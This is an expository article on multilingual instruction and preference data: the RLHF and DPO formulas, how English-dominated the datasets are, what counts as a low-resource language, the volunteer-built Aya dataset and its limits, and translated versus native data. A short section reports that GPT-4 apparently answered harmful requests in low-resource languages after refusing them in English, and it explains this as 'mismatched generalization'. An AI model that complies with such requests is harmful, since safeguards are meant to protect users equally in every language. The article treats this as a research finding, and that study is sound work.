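# Multilingual instruction and preference data for aligning language models beyond English

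## How models are tuned on instructions and preferences, and why the data are mostly English

Multilingual instruction and preference data are collections of prompts, answers and human judgments that developers use to make language models helpful and safe in languages other than English. A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is. Developers turn a language model into an assistant in several rounds of training, and they have relied mostly on English data for the later rounds. This leaves open whether data translated from English can replace native data, which fluent speakers write from scratch in their own language. It also leaves open how much training in one language can be expected to change a model's behaviour in another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer.

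### From pretraining to refusal

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training, teaches a model only to predict the next word across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. If a tenant asks a freshly pretrained model for a letter to the landlord about a leaking tap, it might write the letter, but it might equally write a second writing exercise, because requests like the tenant's often appear on web pages in lists of exercises. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) start from this mismatch between continuing a web page and doing what a user wants in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they turned OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. A model also picks up most of its Hindi or Swahili during pretraining, since a web crawl gathers text in many languages whether or not anyone planned to include them.

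The next round is instruction tuning. People write requests paired with good answers, called instruction data, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. A model tuned this way responds to a request for a letter by writing the letter. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage, some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers.

There are many acceptable ways to write a letter to a landlord about a faulty tap, and it is easier to pick the better of two letters than to write the best one. In preference training, the model therefore drafts several answers and people compare them. For example, one letter might name the fault and propose a date for the repair, while the other complains for a page without mentioning the tap. The prompt, the two letters and a person's choice between them make up one item of preference data. Ouyang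 and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model, a second model that scores answers, to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group of people. What makes a good letter to a landlord may well differ between languages, and English comparisons don't capture those differences.

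If the tenant asks for a letter that threatens the landlord with violence, a model that has only learned to comply may write it. When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness, even for potentially harmful requests, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Refusal training addresses this problem with the same kinds of data, using instruction pairs in which the good answer is a refusal and preference pairs in which the refusal is preferred. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then employ people to look for harmful requests that still get through, and train the model again on what they find.

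### The mathematics of a preference

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. If two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a person prefers the first with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

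Here $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the clear letter has a reward of 1.5 and the rambling one 0.5, the clear letter wins with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. This is a problem for multilingual work because the tenant's request in English and the same request in Swahili are two different prompts, and comparisons made separately within each language do not determine how the scores in one relate to the scores in the other.

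Training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both, now generally known as DPO. They begin with the goal of RLHF: a language model $\pi$ that earns high rewards without straying too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the instruction-tuned model. A number $\beta$ sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution:

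$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hardly practical. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

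$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is positive if training has made answer $y$ more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable.

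The two letters can illustrate the calculation, with invented numbers and $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the clear letter from −42 to −38 and lowers that of the rambling letter from −40 to −46. The log-ratios are then +4 and −6. Multiplying them by $\beta$ gives 0.4 and −0.6, which differ by 1.0, so the loss drops to $-\log \sigma(1)$, or 0.313. If the difference were −1.0 instead, the loss would be 1.313.

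The size of each correction also depends on this difference. The pair's weight starts at 0.5, falls to 0.27 when the difference favors the preferred letter by 1.0, and rises to 0.73 when it favors the other letter by 1.0, so the model changes most on the pairs it still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model's output could degenerate. The method is attractive mostly for practical reasons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

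No term in the loss refers to a language. Training on an English pair directly changes the probabilities of the two English responses in it. Whether it also changes the probability of a Swahili response depends on how much the model uses the same parameters for both languages, which the loss does not specify.

### How English the early datasets were

The InstructGPT data were over 96% English. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), which describes a volunteer project that collected instructions in 65 languages, compares the public datasets that followed and shows that they were often mostly English too. The table gives a selection of figures from that comparison, which is now dated.

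| Dataset | Languages | English share | How its makers produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1 | 100% | Text generated by a model |
| P3 | 1 | 100% | Templates over English datasets |
| Flan 2022 | 60 | 100% | Templates over English datasets |
| Llama 2 tuning data | 27 | 90% | Human annotation and existing datasets |
| Okapi | 26 | 45% | Machine translation from English |
| xP3 | 46 | 39% | Templates over existing datasets |
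| Bactrian-X | 52 | 2% | Machine translation and generated text |
| Aya Dataset | 65 | 2% | Human annotation |

(Flan's 60 languages and 100% English cannot both be exact; perhaps the other languages round away to nothing.)

Templated data come from existing labelled datasets. For example, a film review labelled "positive" becomes a prompt asking whether the reviewer liked the film, paired with a one-word answer. A single fixed wording can turn thousands of reviews into instruction data. Templating and machine translation are both cheap, which explains why every dataset in the lower half of the table with less than half its text in English, apart from Aya, came from templates or translation. A low English share is therefore weak evidence that speakers of other languages had any influence on the content.

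The data are mostly English for practical reasons. OpenAI's customers wrote mostly English prompts, and those prompts became training data. Most makers of instruction datasets came from a few countries, as Singh and colleagues point out, and they had trouble reaching fluent speakers of many languages. Once large English datasets existed, reusing them cost far less than building new ones in a language such as Yoruba.

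Safety data show the same imbalance. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, concludes that most safety methods still depend on large annotated datasets that most languages lack. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 safety datasets. They examined only Hausa, Swahili and French, and found no native data on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili.

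### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is, roughly, one with little digital text or labelled data. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers that use the term, found limited consensus on its meaning.

The best-known scheme for classifying languages by available data comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They counted labelled datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, and used the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text. They then used these two counts to sort languages into six classes. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages with practically no data, 88% of all those they classified. Class 5 holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Singh and colleagues call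 classes 0 to 2 low-resource, class 3 mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 high-resource. Under this grouping, Hindi, Arabic, Serbian and Basque are high-resource and Norwegian is low-resource. The labels are based on data counts, so they don't necessarily match how well a current model handles a language.

The main alternative measures web text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, went by a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. A share above 1% makes a language high-resource, a share between 0.1% and 1% medium-resource, and anything less low-resource. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the same thresholds to a newer list, and the results often differ from the Aya grouping:

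| Language | Joshi classes, in the Aya grouping | Share of web text, 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | High | Medium |
| Hindi | High | Medium |
| Indonesian | Mid | High |
| Bengali | Mid | Medium |
| Urdu | Mid | Low |
| Swahili | Low | Low |

Even where classifications agree, they are open to question. Deng and colleagues classified Bengali as low-resource in 2023, although it has some 285 million native speakers. Swahili is low-resource in both columns, but Onuoha and colleagues treat it as mid-resource because it has more safety datasets than Hausa. Other schemes use different criteria. *BYOL* (2026) counts words in a cleaned web corpus and defines low-resource languages as those with between 5 million and 2 billion words, with a separate tier below that. *MaXIFE* (2025) combines numbers of speakers, web content and Wikipedia articles with the opinions of linguists and native speakers.

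For pretraining, the share of web text is probably the more relevant measure, since it approximates how much text in a language a model was trained on. The Joshi classes also reflect whether researchers have built labelled datasets. Under either measure, an average for "low-resource languages" means little without a list of the languages included, because a poor result in Bengali would count against the low-resource group in one study and the mid-resource group in another.

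### Two expectations about transfer

*Jailbroken* (2023), a study of why safety training fails, introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases in which a model's abilities extend beyond what its safety training covers. This gives a theoretical reason to expect safety failures outside English, because pretraining covers many languages and refusal training has covered few. A model may therefore understand a request for a threatening letter in a language in which it never learned to refuse. Deng and colleagues explain the failures they found this way, as do Yong and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages after refusing them in English.

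If this account is right, the danger should be greatest in languages that the model knows well enough to be useful in but that its safety training left out. In rarer languages, where the model has read almost no text, it cannot follow a harmful request and will produce nonsense or misunderstand what was asked.

The opposing expectation is that refusal training in English should carry over to other languages without further data. If a model represents the meaning of a request in much the same way in every language, the training attaches refusal to that meaning rather than to the English words. InstructGPT gave this view some early support. Ouyang and colleagues found that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which GPT-3 usually did not, although little of its training data was in those languages. The evidence is limited, because the model followed these instructions only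 sometimes and following an instruction is different from refusing one. Still, the result is hard to explain if tuning affects only the language of the tuning data.

There is still evidence for both expectations. Some of the studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed found that safety training mainly helped languages with good pretraining coverage, while others found a common structure behind refusals in different languages. Both views could be partly right, with refusal carrying over to the extent that pretraining has tied a language to the rest. However, the remedies differ. If mismatched generalization is the main problem, developers need refusal data in many more languages. If refusal carries over mainly through shared meaning, English refusal data may be largely sufficient, and the money is better spent on pretraining text.

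Even with perfect sharing across languages, however, refusal can carry over from English only for harms that the English data cover in some form. Those data are unlikely to cover an insult or a rumour that is dangerous in one region of one country.

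## The Aya project: how volunteers wrote instructions in 65 languages

Knowledge of local insults and rumours has to come from local people. The broadest attempt to collect instruction data from such people is Aya, a volunteer project run in 2023 by Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs), the research lab of the Toronto company Cohere. The word *aya* means "fern" in Twi, a language of Ghana. For about eight months, volunteers typed requests and answers in their own languages into a website and corrected what others had typed. Singh and colleagues, who organized the work, published the result in February 2024 as the Aya Dataset, with 204,114 request-and-answer pairs in 65 languages. They also published the Aya Collection, which is about 2,500 times larger and consists of templated and machine-translated text. A model described as "trained on Aya" may have been trained on either one.

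### Writing, editing and rating

The website, the Aya Annotation Platform, had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. The dataset's fact sheet lists only 2,007 contributors in 110 countries, probably because the others signed up and submitted nothing. About 46% of users worked in a phone browser. At first people could sign in only through Discord, a chat service that few people use in some countries. Singh and colleagues saw users join from several new countries once they also accepted Google accounts. India had the most users, 346, while Afghanistan and Kuwait had one each. More than two thirds of users were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men.

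The organizers started from the 101 languages of mT5, an older multilingual model. Some of these never attracted enough volunteers, while Wolof was not on the list but was added because its speakers contributed enough. The project relied heavily on 84 "Language Ambassadors", native speakers who recruited others and spotted problems in their language's data. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but withdrew as civil war broke out in Myanmar, and the Armenian ambassador also left because of a conflict. The amount of data for a language therefore does not reliably reflect its number of speakers.

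Volunteers could do three tasks on the platform, one of which was writing a prompt and an answer from scratch. The organizers encouraged them to draw on their own history, literature and region. One Malay volunteer asked what *nasi lemak* is and described the rice cooked in coconut milk. A Persian volunteer asked how many nests the pigeon tower at Meybod holds and answered four thousand. The guidelines required correct grammar, a clear instruction, and a correct answer in full sentences. They also barred text from language models, which is hard to enforce.

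Volunteers could also edit an existing pair. They first gave it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, then rewrote the prompt, the answer or both if they could improve them. The pairs came from other volunteers, templated datasets, the older multilingual collection xP3 and about a million machine translations. Newcomers also learned from these examples what an instruction looks like, which was not obvious to everyone. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic in which the prompt was a passage of text and the answer was its continuation, with no instruction.

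Finally, volunteers could rate someone else's edit on a scale from 1 ("much worse than the original") to 5 ("much better"), with 3 for no noticeable difference. If they gave less than a 5, they could edit the pair again. This step came close to producing preference data, because a rating of 5 means that a volunteer judged one version better than another. But editors could change the prompt as well as the answer, so the two answers don't always respond to the same request. Singh and colleagues presented the dataset only as instruction data.

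### The Aya Score

In the beginning, volunteers earned points mainly for volume: two for each new pair and up to three for each edit. Halfway through the project, the organizers introduced the Aya Score, which also depends on what other volunteers thought of the work. For each person it is

$$\text{Score} = \max(0,\ \hat{Q} - 3)\cdot E \;+\; \frac{T_+}{T}\cdot C$$

Here $E$ is the number of edits the person made, and $\hat{Q}$ is the average rating others gave those edits. The person wrote $C$ pairs from scratch, of which $T$ received a vote and $T_+$ received a thumbs-up.

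Suppose a volunteer has made 200 edits with an average rating of 4.2 and written 100 new pairs. Others voted on 50 of those pairs and approved 40. The edits count for $1.2 \times 200 = 240$ and the new pairs for $0.8 \times 100 = 80$, so the score is 320. If the average rating were 3.0, meaning the edits on average improved nothing, they would count for zero and the score would fall to 80. An edit can count for up to 2 and a new pair for at most 1, although inventing a good question is arguably harder.

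After the change, volunteers submitted more new pairs and more edits, and their answers became markedly longer. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the score. That is plausible, but the before-and-after comparison had no control group, and the pool of volunteers kept changing (the average volunteer was active on five days). The formula also has no term for length, so the score could only have lengthened answers through the raters, whom the guidelines encouraged to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

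Editing made answers 25% longer on average, and 40% longer when the original text came from another volunteer. Longer prompt-and-answer pairs also tended to get more approval (a correlation of 0.27), so length accounts for about 7% of the variation in approval. The organizers had told people that longer answers were better, so this modest correlation is weak evidence that longer answers actually were better. Raters also weren't neutral because they could see the name of the person whose edit they were judging, and they competed with that person on the same public leaderboard.

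### What the 204,114 pairs consist of

Singh and colleagues applied two rules before release. A language needed at least 50 contributions, and an edited pair needed an edit distance of at least 5 from its earlier version. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Adding a missing full stop gives a distance of 1, so a pair with no other change was left out. A pair in which the answer "Salvador" was expanded into a sentence about the capital of Bahia easily meets the threshold. The threshold is stricter for Chinese than for Portuguese, because five Chinese characters can be an entire phrase.

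| Origin of the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 138,844 | 68.0% |
| Edited from volunteers' pairs | 43,641 | 21.4% |
| Edited from templated datasets | 11,013 | 5.4% |
| Edited from machine translations | 7,757 | 3.8% |
| Edited from xP3 | 2,859 | 1.4% |

About two thirds of the dataset is native data under a strict definition, or 89% if the definition includes text that volunteers wrote and a volunteer later edited. Volunteers did not write the original text of the remaining 11%, and some of it may carry traces of translation that the editor missed.

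Neither rule concerns quality, so the release includes every pair that volunteers wrote from scratch, even those that others voted down. It also includes the edited versions, which means a weak answer and its improvement can both be in the training data as separate examples of how to respond. Anyone who wants only the better version has to filter the dataset themselves.

Aya classifies 22 of the 65 languages as high-resource, 12 as mid-resource and 31 as low-resource. The volunteers' contributions were distributed differently from text on the web. Asian languages received 58.8% of contributions, African languages 27.4%, and languages from Europe, Latin America and elsewhere the remaining 13.8%. The number of pairs per language ranges from 79 for Kurdish to 14,597 for Malagasy, a low-resource language and the main one in Madagascar. An even split would give each language about 3,140.

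The length of the answers varies just as much. In Yoruba, the average answer is about 26 times as long as the average prompt, while in Japanese the answers are 31% shorter than the prompts. These ratios seem to reflect what a few people chose to ask and how much they enjoyed explaining, rather than the languages themselves. A model trained on the data may therefore learn to give long answers in Yoruba and short ones in Japanese.

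### One person for all the Zulu

A language can have many pairs written by only a few people. According to Singh and colleagues, the median language had 15 annotators, and in 12 languages five or fewer people wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi had one annotator each, although each language has more than ten million native speakers. English had the most annotators, 130, but it was a second language for 95 of them.

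Peer review doesn't work well in such cases. It relied on volunteers who knew the same language checking each other's work, but Zulu had only one annotator. The Aya Score doesn't help either, since both of its weights depend on other people's judgments. Four or five annotators can review each other's work, but they could easily miss a misunderstanding of the task that they all share. The quality of the data for these languages therefore depends almost entirely on one person or a few people.

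The organizers wanted the new pairs to be "representative of their language, culture, literature, history, and region". How well the dataset meets this goal depends on what "representative" means. One fluent speaker is enough to produce grammatical, idiomatic Zulu without the errors a translation system would introduce. One speaker can also supply facts that an English dataset would probably lack. The Telugu ambassador, for example, made sure to include as many *Sathakams* as the team could find. These are poems in a traditional genre that Telugu schools teach and that chatbots handled badly.

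It is much harder to defend the claim that the data show what speakers of a language believe, value or find offensive, because that would require a sample that resembles the population of speakers. Aya's volunteers were mostly young men with internet access and an interest in the project, and the organizers set no quotas. Adding annotators reduces each individual's influence but doesn't change who volunteers, so even Malagasy, where the work was spread most evenly, has this problem. Some contributors wrote with their grandparents, but the data don't show how common such exceptions were.

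Singh and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their example is French, where annotators might write a lot about the food and songs of France but little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. The problem is particularly serious for safety. A harmful rumour may be familiar in one province and unknown in the next, so if the only annotator comes from a province where it is unknown, it will be missing from the data and no reviewer will notice. It seems fairer to describe the Aya Dataset as text by fluent speakers, some of whom supplied local knowledge, than as a record of 65 cultures.

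### The Aya Collection

Volunteers could not produce data at the scale of the English datasets, so the organizers also assembled existing data into the Aya Collection. It contains 513 million pairs in 114 languages, drawn from 44 templated and 19 translated datasets.

For the templated part, fluent speakers chose datasets in their languages and wrote the templates themselves. For an Amharic question-answering dataset, for example, they wrote several prompts in Amharic. Earlier collections had mostly used English templates or machine translations of them. Some Aya templates are still in English, including those for a set of tweets in African languages labeled for positive or negative sentiment. Templated data can also contain much native text. Telugu speakers contributed recipes, jokes and riddles, and Tamil speakers contributed stories; only the request around each text came from a template.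 Because of a few such contributors, some low-resource languages, including Somali and Amharic, have longer answers in the Collection than many high-resource languages.

For the translated part, Singh and colleagues translated English datasets into 101 languages, or 114 counting dialects, with the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), an open translation model. NLLB was trained on single sentences and tends to stop partway through a paragraph, so they split each text into sentences, translated these one at a time and joined the results. This avoids the missing text, but each sentence is translated without the context of the previous one, which can be needed to get pronouns and the level of politeness right.

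Singh and colleagues estimated the quality of the translations with ChrF++, which measures how far a translation overlaps with a human one in short sequences of characters and words, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for identical text. Over the project's languages, the mean score for translation out of English is 48.17, with a minimum of 10.9 and a maximum of 69.6. They say that they read this "optimistically" as good enough, but the scores are the ones NLLB's developers had published for FLORES, a standard set of test sentences, not measurements of Aya's own translations. A joke, a riddle or a line of dialogue may well be harder to translate than a typical test sentence. Some languages also score far below the average, and a score near 11 means that the output shares very little with a human translation. When the organizers inspected the output, they found such serious errors in Arabic in Latin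 script and in Minangkabau in Arabic script that they dropped both.

The organizers' list of source datasets includes some with very short answers, although they say they deliberately left out datasets likely to yield one-word answers. Answers average 7 characters in a translated word-prediction dataset and 6 in a paraphrase dataset. Anyone training an assistant on the Collection should probably choose which of its datasets to use.

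### What a thumbs-up can show

Singh and colleagues compared the sources using the votes that volunteers cast before editing. For each of the 40 datasets with at least 20 votes, they computed an approval ratio, the number of thumbs-up divided by all votes. Pairs that Aya's volunteers had written from scratch had the highest average, about 0.81, and xP3 had the lowest, about 0.50. The machine-translated datasets fell in between, all above 0.50.

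The gap between 0.81 and 0.50 is large and consistent with speakers preferring native text, but xP3 also differs from the volunteers' pairs in other ways. Its task instructions are all in English, and many of its answers are only a word or two long, which counted as a defect under the guidelines. A Telugu speaker who voted against an xP3 pair may have disliked the English, the brevity or the content, and we can't tell which from a thumbs-down. Figures for single datasets are also uncertain. With only 20 votes and a true approval rate of 0.50, chance alone can move the result by 0.2 in either direction.

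A thumbs-up shows that at least one fluent speaker taking part in the project found a pair acceptable at a glance. It doesn't show that the answer is factually right, since the platform didn't ask voters to look anything up. It also doesn't show that a model learns more from pairs that people like, which can only be tested by training models on both approved and rejected pairs. Somebody might approve a charming answer about a local festival and reject a clumsy translated one, even if only the translated one teaches a model something new, such as how to follow a complicated instruction.

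### What the dataset leaves out

The Aya Dataset covers fewer than 1% of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and often only one variety of each language it includes. The Malay data, for example, contain no contributions in the regional dialects that many people in Malaysia speak. Only 6.6% of users named a dialect when they registered. The platform also offered no way to relabel an annotation that appeared under the wrong language.

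The organizers kept languages strictly apart so that developers could sort the data easily. But many multilingual people switch languages within a conversation or a sentence. If a model learns only from separated data, its training includes no mixed-language requests, whether harmless or harmful.

In French, Japanese, Yoruba and many other languages, writers must choose how formally to address the reader. Singh and colleagues left this choice to each annotator and asked those in doubt to imagine the voice they would expect from a language model. This respects local norms, but in a language with few annotators, one person's choices determine how formally the model addresses users. Grammatical gender raises the same problem, since a French answer that mentions "a teacher" must use both the masculine and feminine forms or pick one.

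The platform's most direct safety limitation was that it had no flag for toxic text. Reviewers could report a problem only in a free-text box. Singh and colleagues received no reports of hateful or toxic speech in eight months and consider the risk low because people checked so much of the data. That reasoning is fair for languages with many active reviewers, but less reassuring for those with one or two annotators. The guidelines also did not cover how to answer a harmful request. In effect, models can learn to be helpful in 65 languages from the Aya Dataset, but they have to learn refusal from other data, such as the later Aya Red-teaming dataset of harmful prompts.

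### Unpaid work

The volunteers were unpaid. Those who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions earned certificates and project clothing, and the most active appear by name in the documentation. But the organizers could not ship clothing to Somalia or Yemen, and sending a single T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated 294 US dollars. Professional annotators who corrected translated prompts for the accompanying Aya Evaluation Suite earned 30 Canadian dollars an hour.

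Singh and colleagues defend the arrangement by pointing to the volunteers' motives, which they describe as community, identity and social justice. Many took part because they wanted their language to have a place in new technology. The Malagasy ambassador, for instance, was planning events where people would use the data to build speech tools for speakers who cannot read. The open licence supports this argument because it lets any community use the whole dataset for free, whereas companies usually keep the instruction data they pay for to themselves. Fourteen of the paper's 33 authors are listed under the Cohere For AI Community, so some participants gained academic credit as well.

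Paying everyone would also have been expensive, though perhaps affordable. At 30 Canadian dollars an hour, 204,114 pairs would have cost about 510,000 dollars if a pair took five minutes on average. The five minutes is a guess, and the true figure could be half or double that.

One argument against using unpaid volunteers is that companies can profit from their work. The licence lets any company, including Cohere, build commercial products on it. BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu* reports that Cohere reached a valuation of 7 billion US dollars in 2025, and quotes the company's chief AI officer on how much customers in Asia and Europe value a model that is competent in their own language. The organizers kept people working with leaderboards, daily rankings and contests, which get more work out of people without paying for it. Cohere also paid professional annotators for closely related work.

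Unpaid work seems unobjectionable for someone who wrote a few dozen pairs over five days, but it is much harder to defend for the heaviest contributors. At five minutes each, 5,000 contributions take more than 400 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work, in return for a certificate and some clothes. Relying on volunteers can also affect the quality of the data, because it limits contributors to people who can afford to work unpaid, and an organizer who doesn't pay can hardly insist on ten annotators for Zulu. Payment would have made quotas possible, although it might also have tempted people to paste in text from a chatbot. Paying contributors only in the languages that attracted almost no one would probably have improved the dataset more than adding volunteers in the popular ones.

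### Where the data went

Many open projects of 2025 and 2026 use Aya data, usually alongside many other sources. The most influential route for this data has been Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. *DynamixSFT* (2025) lists about 100,000 Aya pairs among the roughly 930,000 examples in the Tülu 3 instruction mixture, or 11%. Those pairs are about half of what the volunteers wrote. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses the omitted half to test whether one can tell the examples in a model's training data from similar ones outside it.

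*Nile-Chat* (2025), a set of models for Egyptian Arabic in Arabic and Latin script, was trained on the Aya Dataset and many other components of Tülu 3, so it may well have taken the Aya data from Tülu 3. *MiniLingua* (2025), a small open model for European languages, combines Aya with the machine-translated Bactrian-X and with question-answer pairs that GPT-4o generated. *VFA* (2026), a method for adding languages to models that process images, takes 100,000 examples from a public compilation that draws on Aya, Bactrian-X and several other datasets. As the pairs pass from one compilation to the next, it becomes harder for a developer to know, for example, that all the Sindhi came from a single person.

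Aya can have very little data for the languages that need it most. *BYOL*, a project to adapt models to languages with little data, had only 688 native pairs from Aya for Chichewa, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, and none for Māori. The developers therefore machine-translated Aya's English, Italian, German, French and Spanish pairs into both languages. As a result, some of the Chichewa data was text that volunteers had originally written in Italian, including any references specific to Italy.

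In the newest mixtures, Aya's share can be very small. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, trains on 957,682 multilingual instruction examples, about a quarter of its text mixture for this stage. Only 17,467 of them, less than 2%, are labelled Aya, and they come from a version marked "synthetic", which suggests that a model wrote at least part of the text. *Multi-SFT* (2026), a newer instruction dataset for European languages, calls Aya the broadest multilingual effort to date but gives two reasons to look elsewhere, its limited depth in each language and the variable quality of its automatically generated portions. The quality problem applies to the Collection and hardly affects the volunteers' own pairs. Limited depth is a problem for both the Kurdish and the Chichewa data, and filtering cannot fix it.

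### What Cohere Labs has released since

Cohere's models have moved away from the project's original broad language coverage and then partly returned to it. Cohere Labs' *Unlocking AI's potential, one language at a time* lists four generations. Aya 101, from 2024, covered 101 languages and was trained on the volunteers' pairs along with templated, translated and generated data. Aya Expanse followed, and then Aya Vision, which also handles images and covers 23 languages. The latest is Tiny Aya, from February 2026.

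*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3.35 billion parameters, trained on 70 languages. It is small enough to run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection, which matters in many of the places where Aya's volunteers lived. One version is meant to be balanced across all the languages, and three others specialize by region: Earth in the languages of Africa and West Asia, Fire in those of South Asia, and Water in those of Europe and the Asia-Pacific. The release included a new multilingual instruction dataset. MPost's *Cohere Unveils Tiny Aya, A Compact Multilingual AI Model For Local Deployment* lists "synthetic data naturalization" among the methods, apparently a way of making machine-generated text read more like human writing.

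Researchers disagree about whether Tiny Aya achieves this balance. Salamanca and colleagues report strong and even performance across languages, but *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that the model strongly favours the languages with the most resources and does worse than other models on low- and mid-resource ones. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since it includes models of up to 9 billion parameters and languages such as Abkhaz and Apurinã that Tiny Aya was probably never meant to cover. But size alone would not explain why the model does relatively well in the largest languages and poorly in the others.

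Two further versions write out their reasoning before they answer. One, described in Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*, reasons in English when it receives requests in 44 other languages. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) introduces the other, which reasons in 45 languages. The model's developers produced much of its training data by translating written reasoning into 34 of those languages. They also mixed in ordinary multilingual instruction data, because a model trained only on reasoning can lose some of its ability to follow instructions and to answer in the user's language.

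## Translated against native instructions: text comparisons and training experiments

A question about fish illustrates most of the ways translation can damage a prompt. The English version is "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". The bleak is a small freshwater fish, but NLLB, the system that produced the Aya Collection's translations, turned the options into *desanimado o cansado*, Spanish for "discouraged or tired", so neither is a fish. As Singh and colleagues point out, if a prompt makes no sense, nobody can say what a good answer would look like. A professional editor corrected the options to *alburno o cansado*. Both options look like gloomy adjectives in English, but only *cansado* does in Spanish, so people who have never heard of an alburno can guess the answer.

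### Wrong meaning, unnatural wording and foreign content

"Discouraged" is a mistranslation, but a translation can also spoil a task while getting the gist of every sentence right. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, give the example of grammar correction. If an English prompt contains an ungrammatical sentence for the model to correct, a translation system may well turn it into a grammatical one, leaving nothing to correct.

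Other translations have the right meaning but sound foreign. Linguists call the traces that translation leaves in a text translationese. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) attributes it to overly literal phrases or sentences, and finds that language models produce it despite being trained on vast amounts of natural text. One of its examples is "gain more quality of life", which is understandable but not what an English writer would normally write. Translationese can also have simpler vocabulary and grammar than a native writer would use. It can be partly corrected, since the models in that study produced more natural text when asked to revise their own translations.

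Finally, a translation can be accurate and fluent and still ask something that hardly anyone in the target culture would ask. *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request about food for Thanksgiving. If the German version mentions *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, a model suggests bread, fruit, pumpkin and potato dishes instead of an American menu. But Christmas matters far more in Germany, so a German user would more likely ask about that. A better translation system would have avoided the error with the fish, and an editor can fix the wording, but someone has to replace the Thanksgiving question.

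### The Aya Evaluation Suite

The fish question comes from the Aya Evaluation Suite, three sets of test prompts that Singh and colleagues released with the Aya Dataset. The native set consists of 1,750 of the volunteers' own pairs, 250 each in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese, Telugu, Turkish and Yoruba. The organizers kept these pairs out of the training data.

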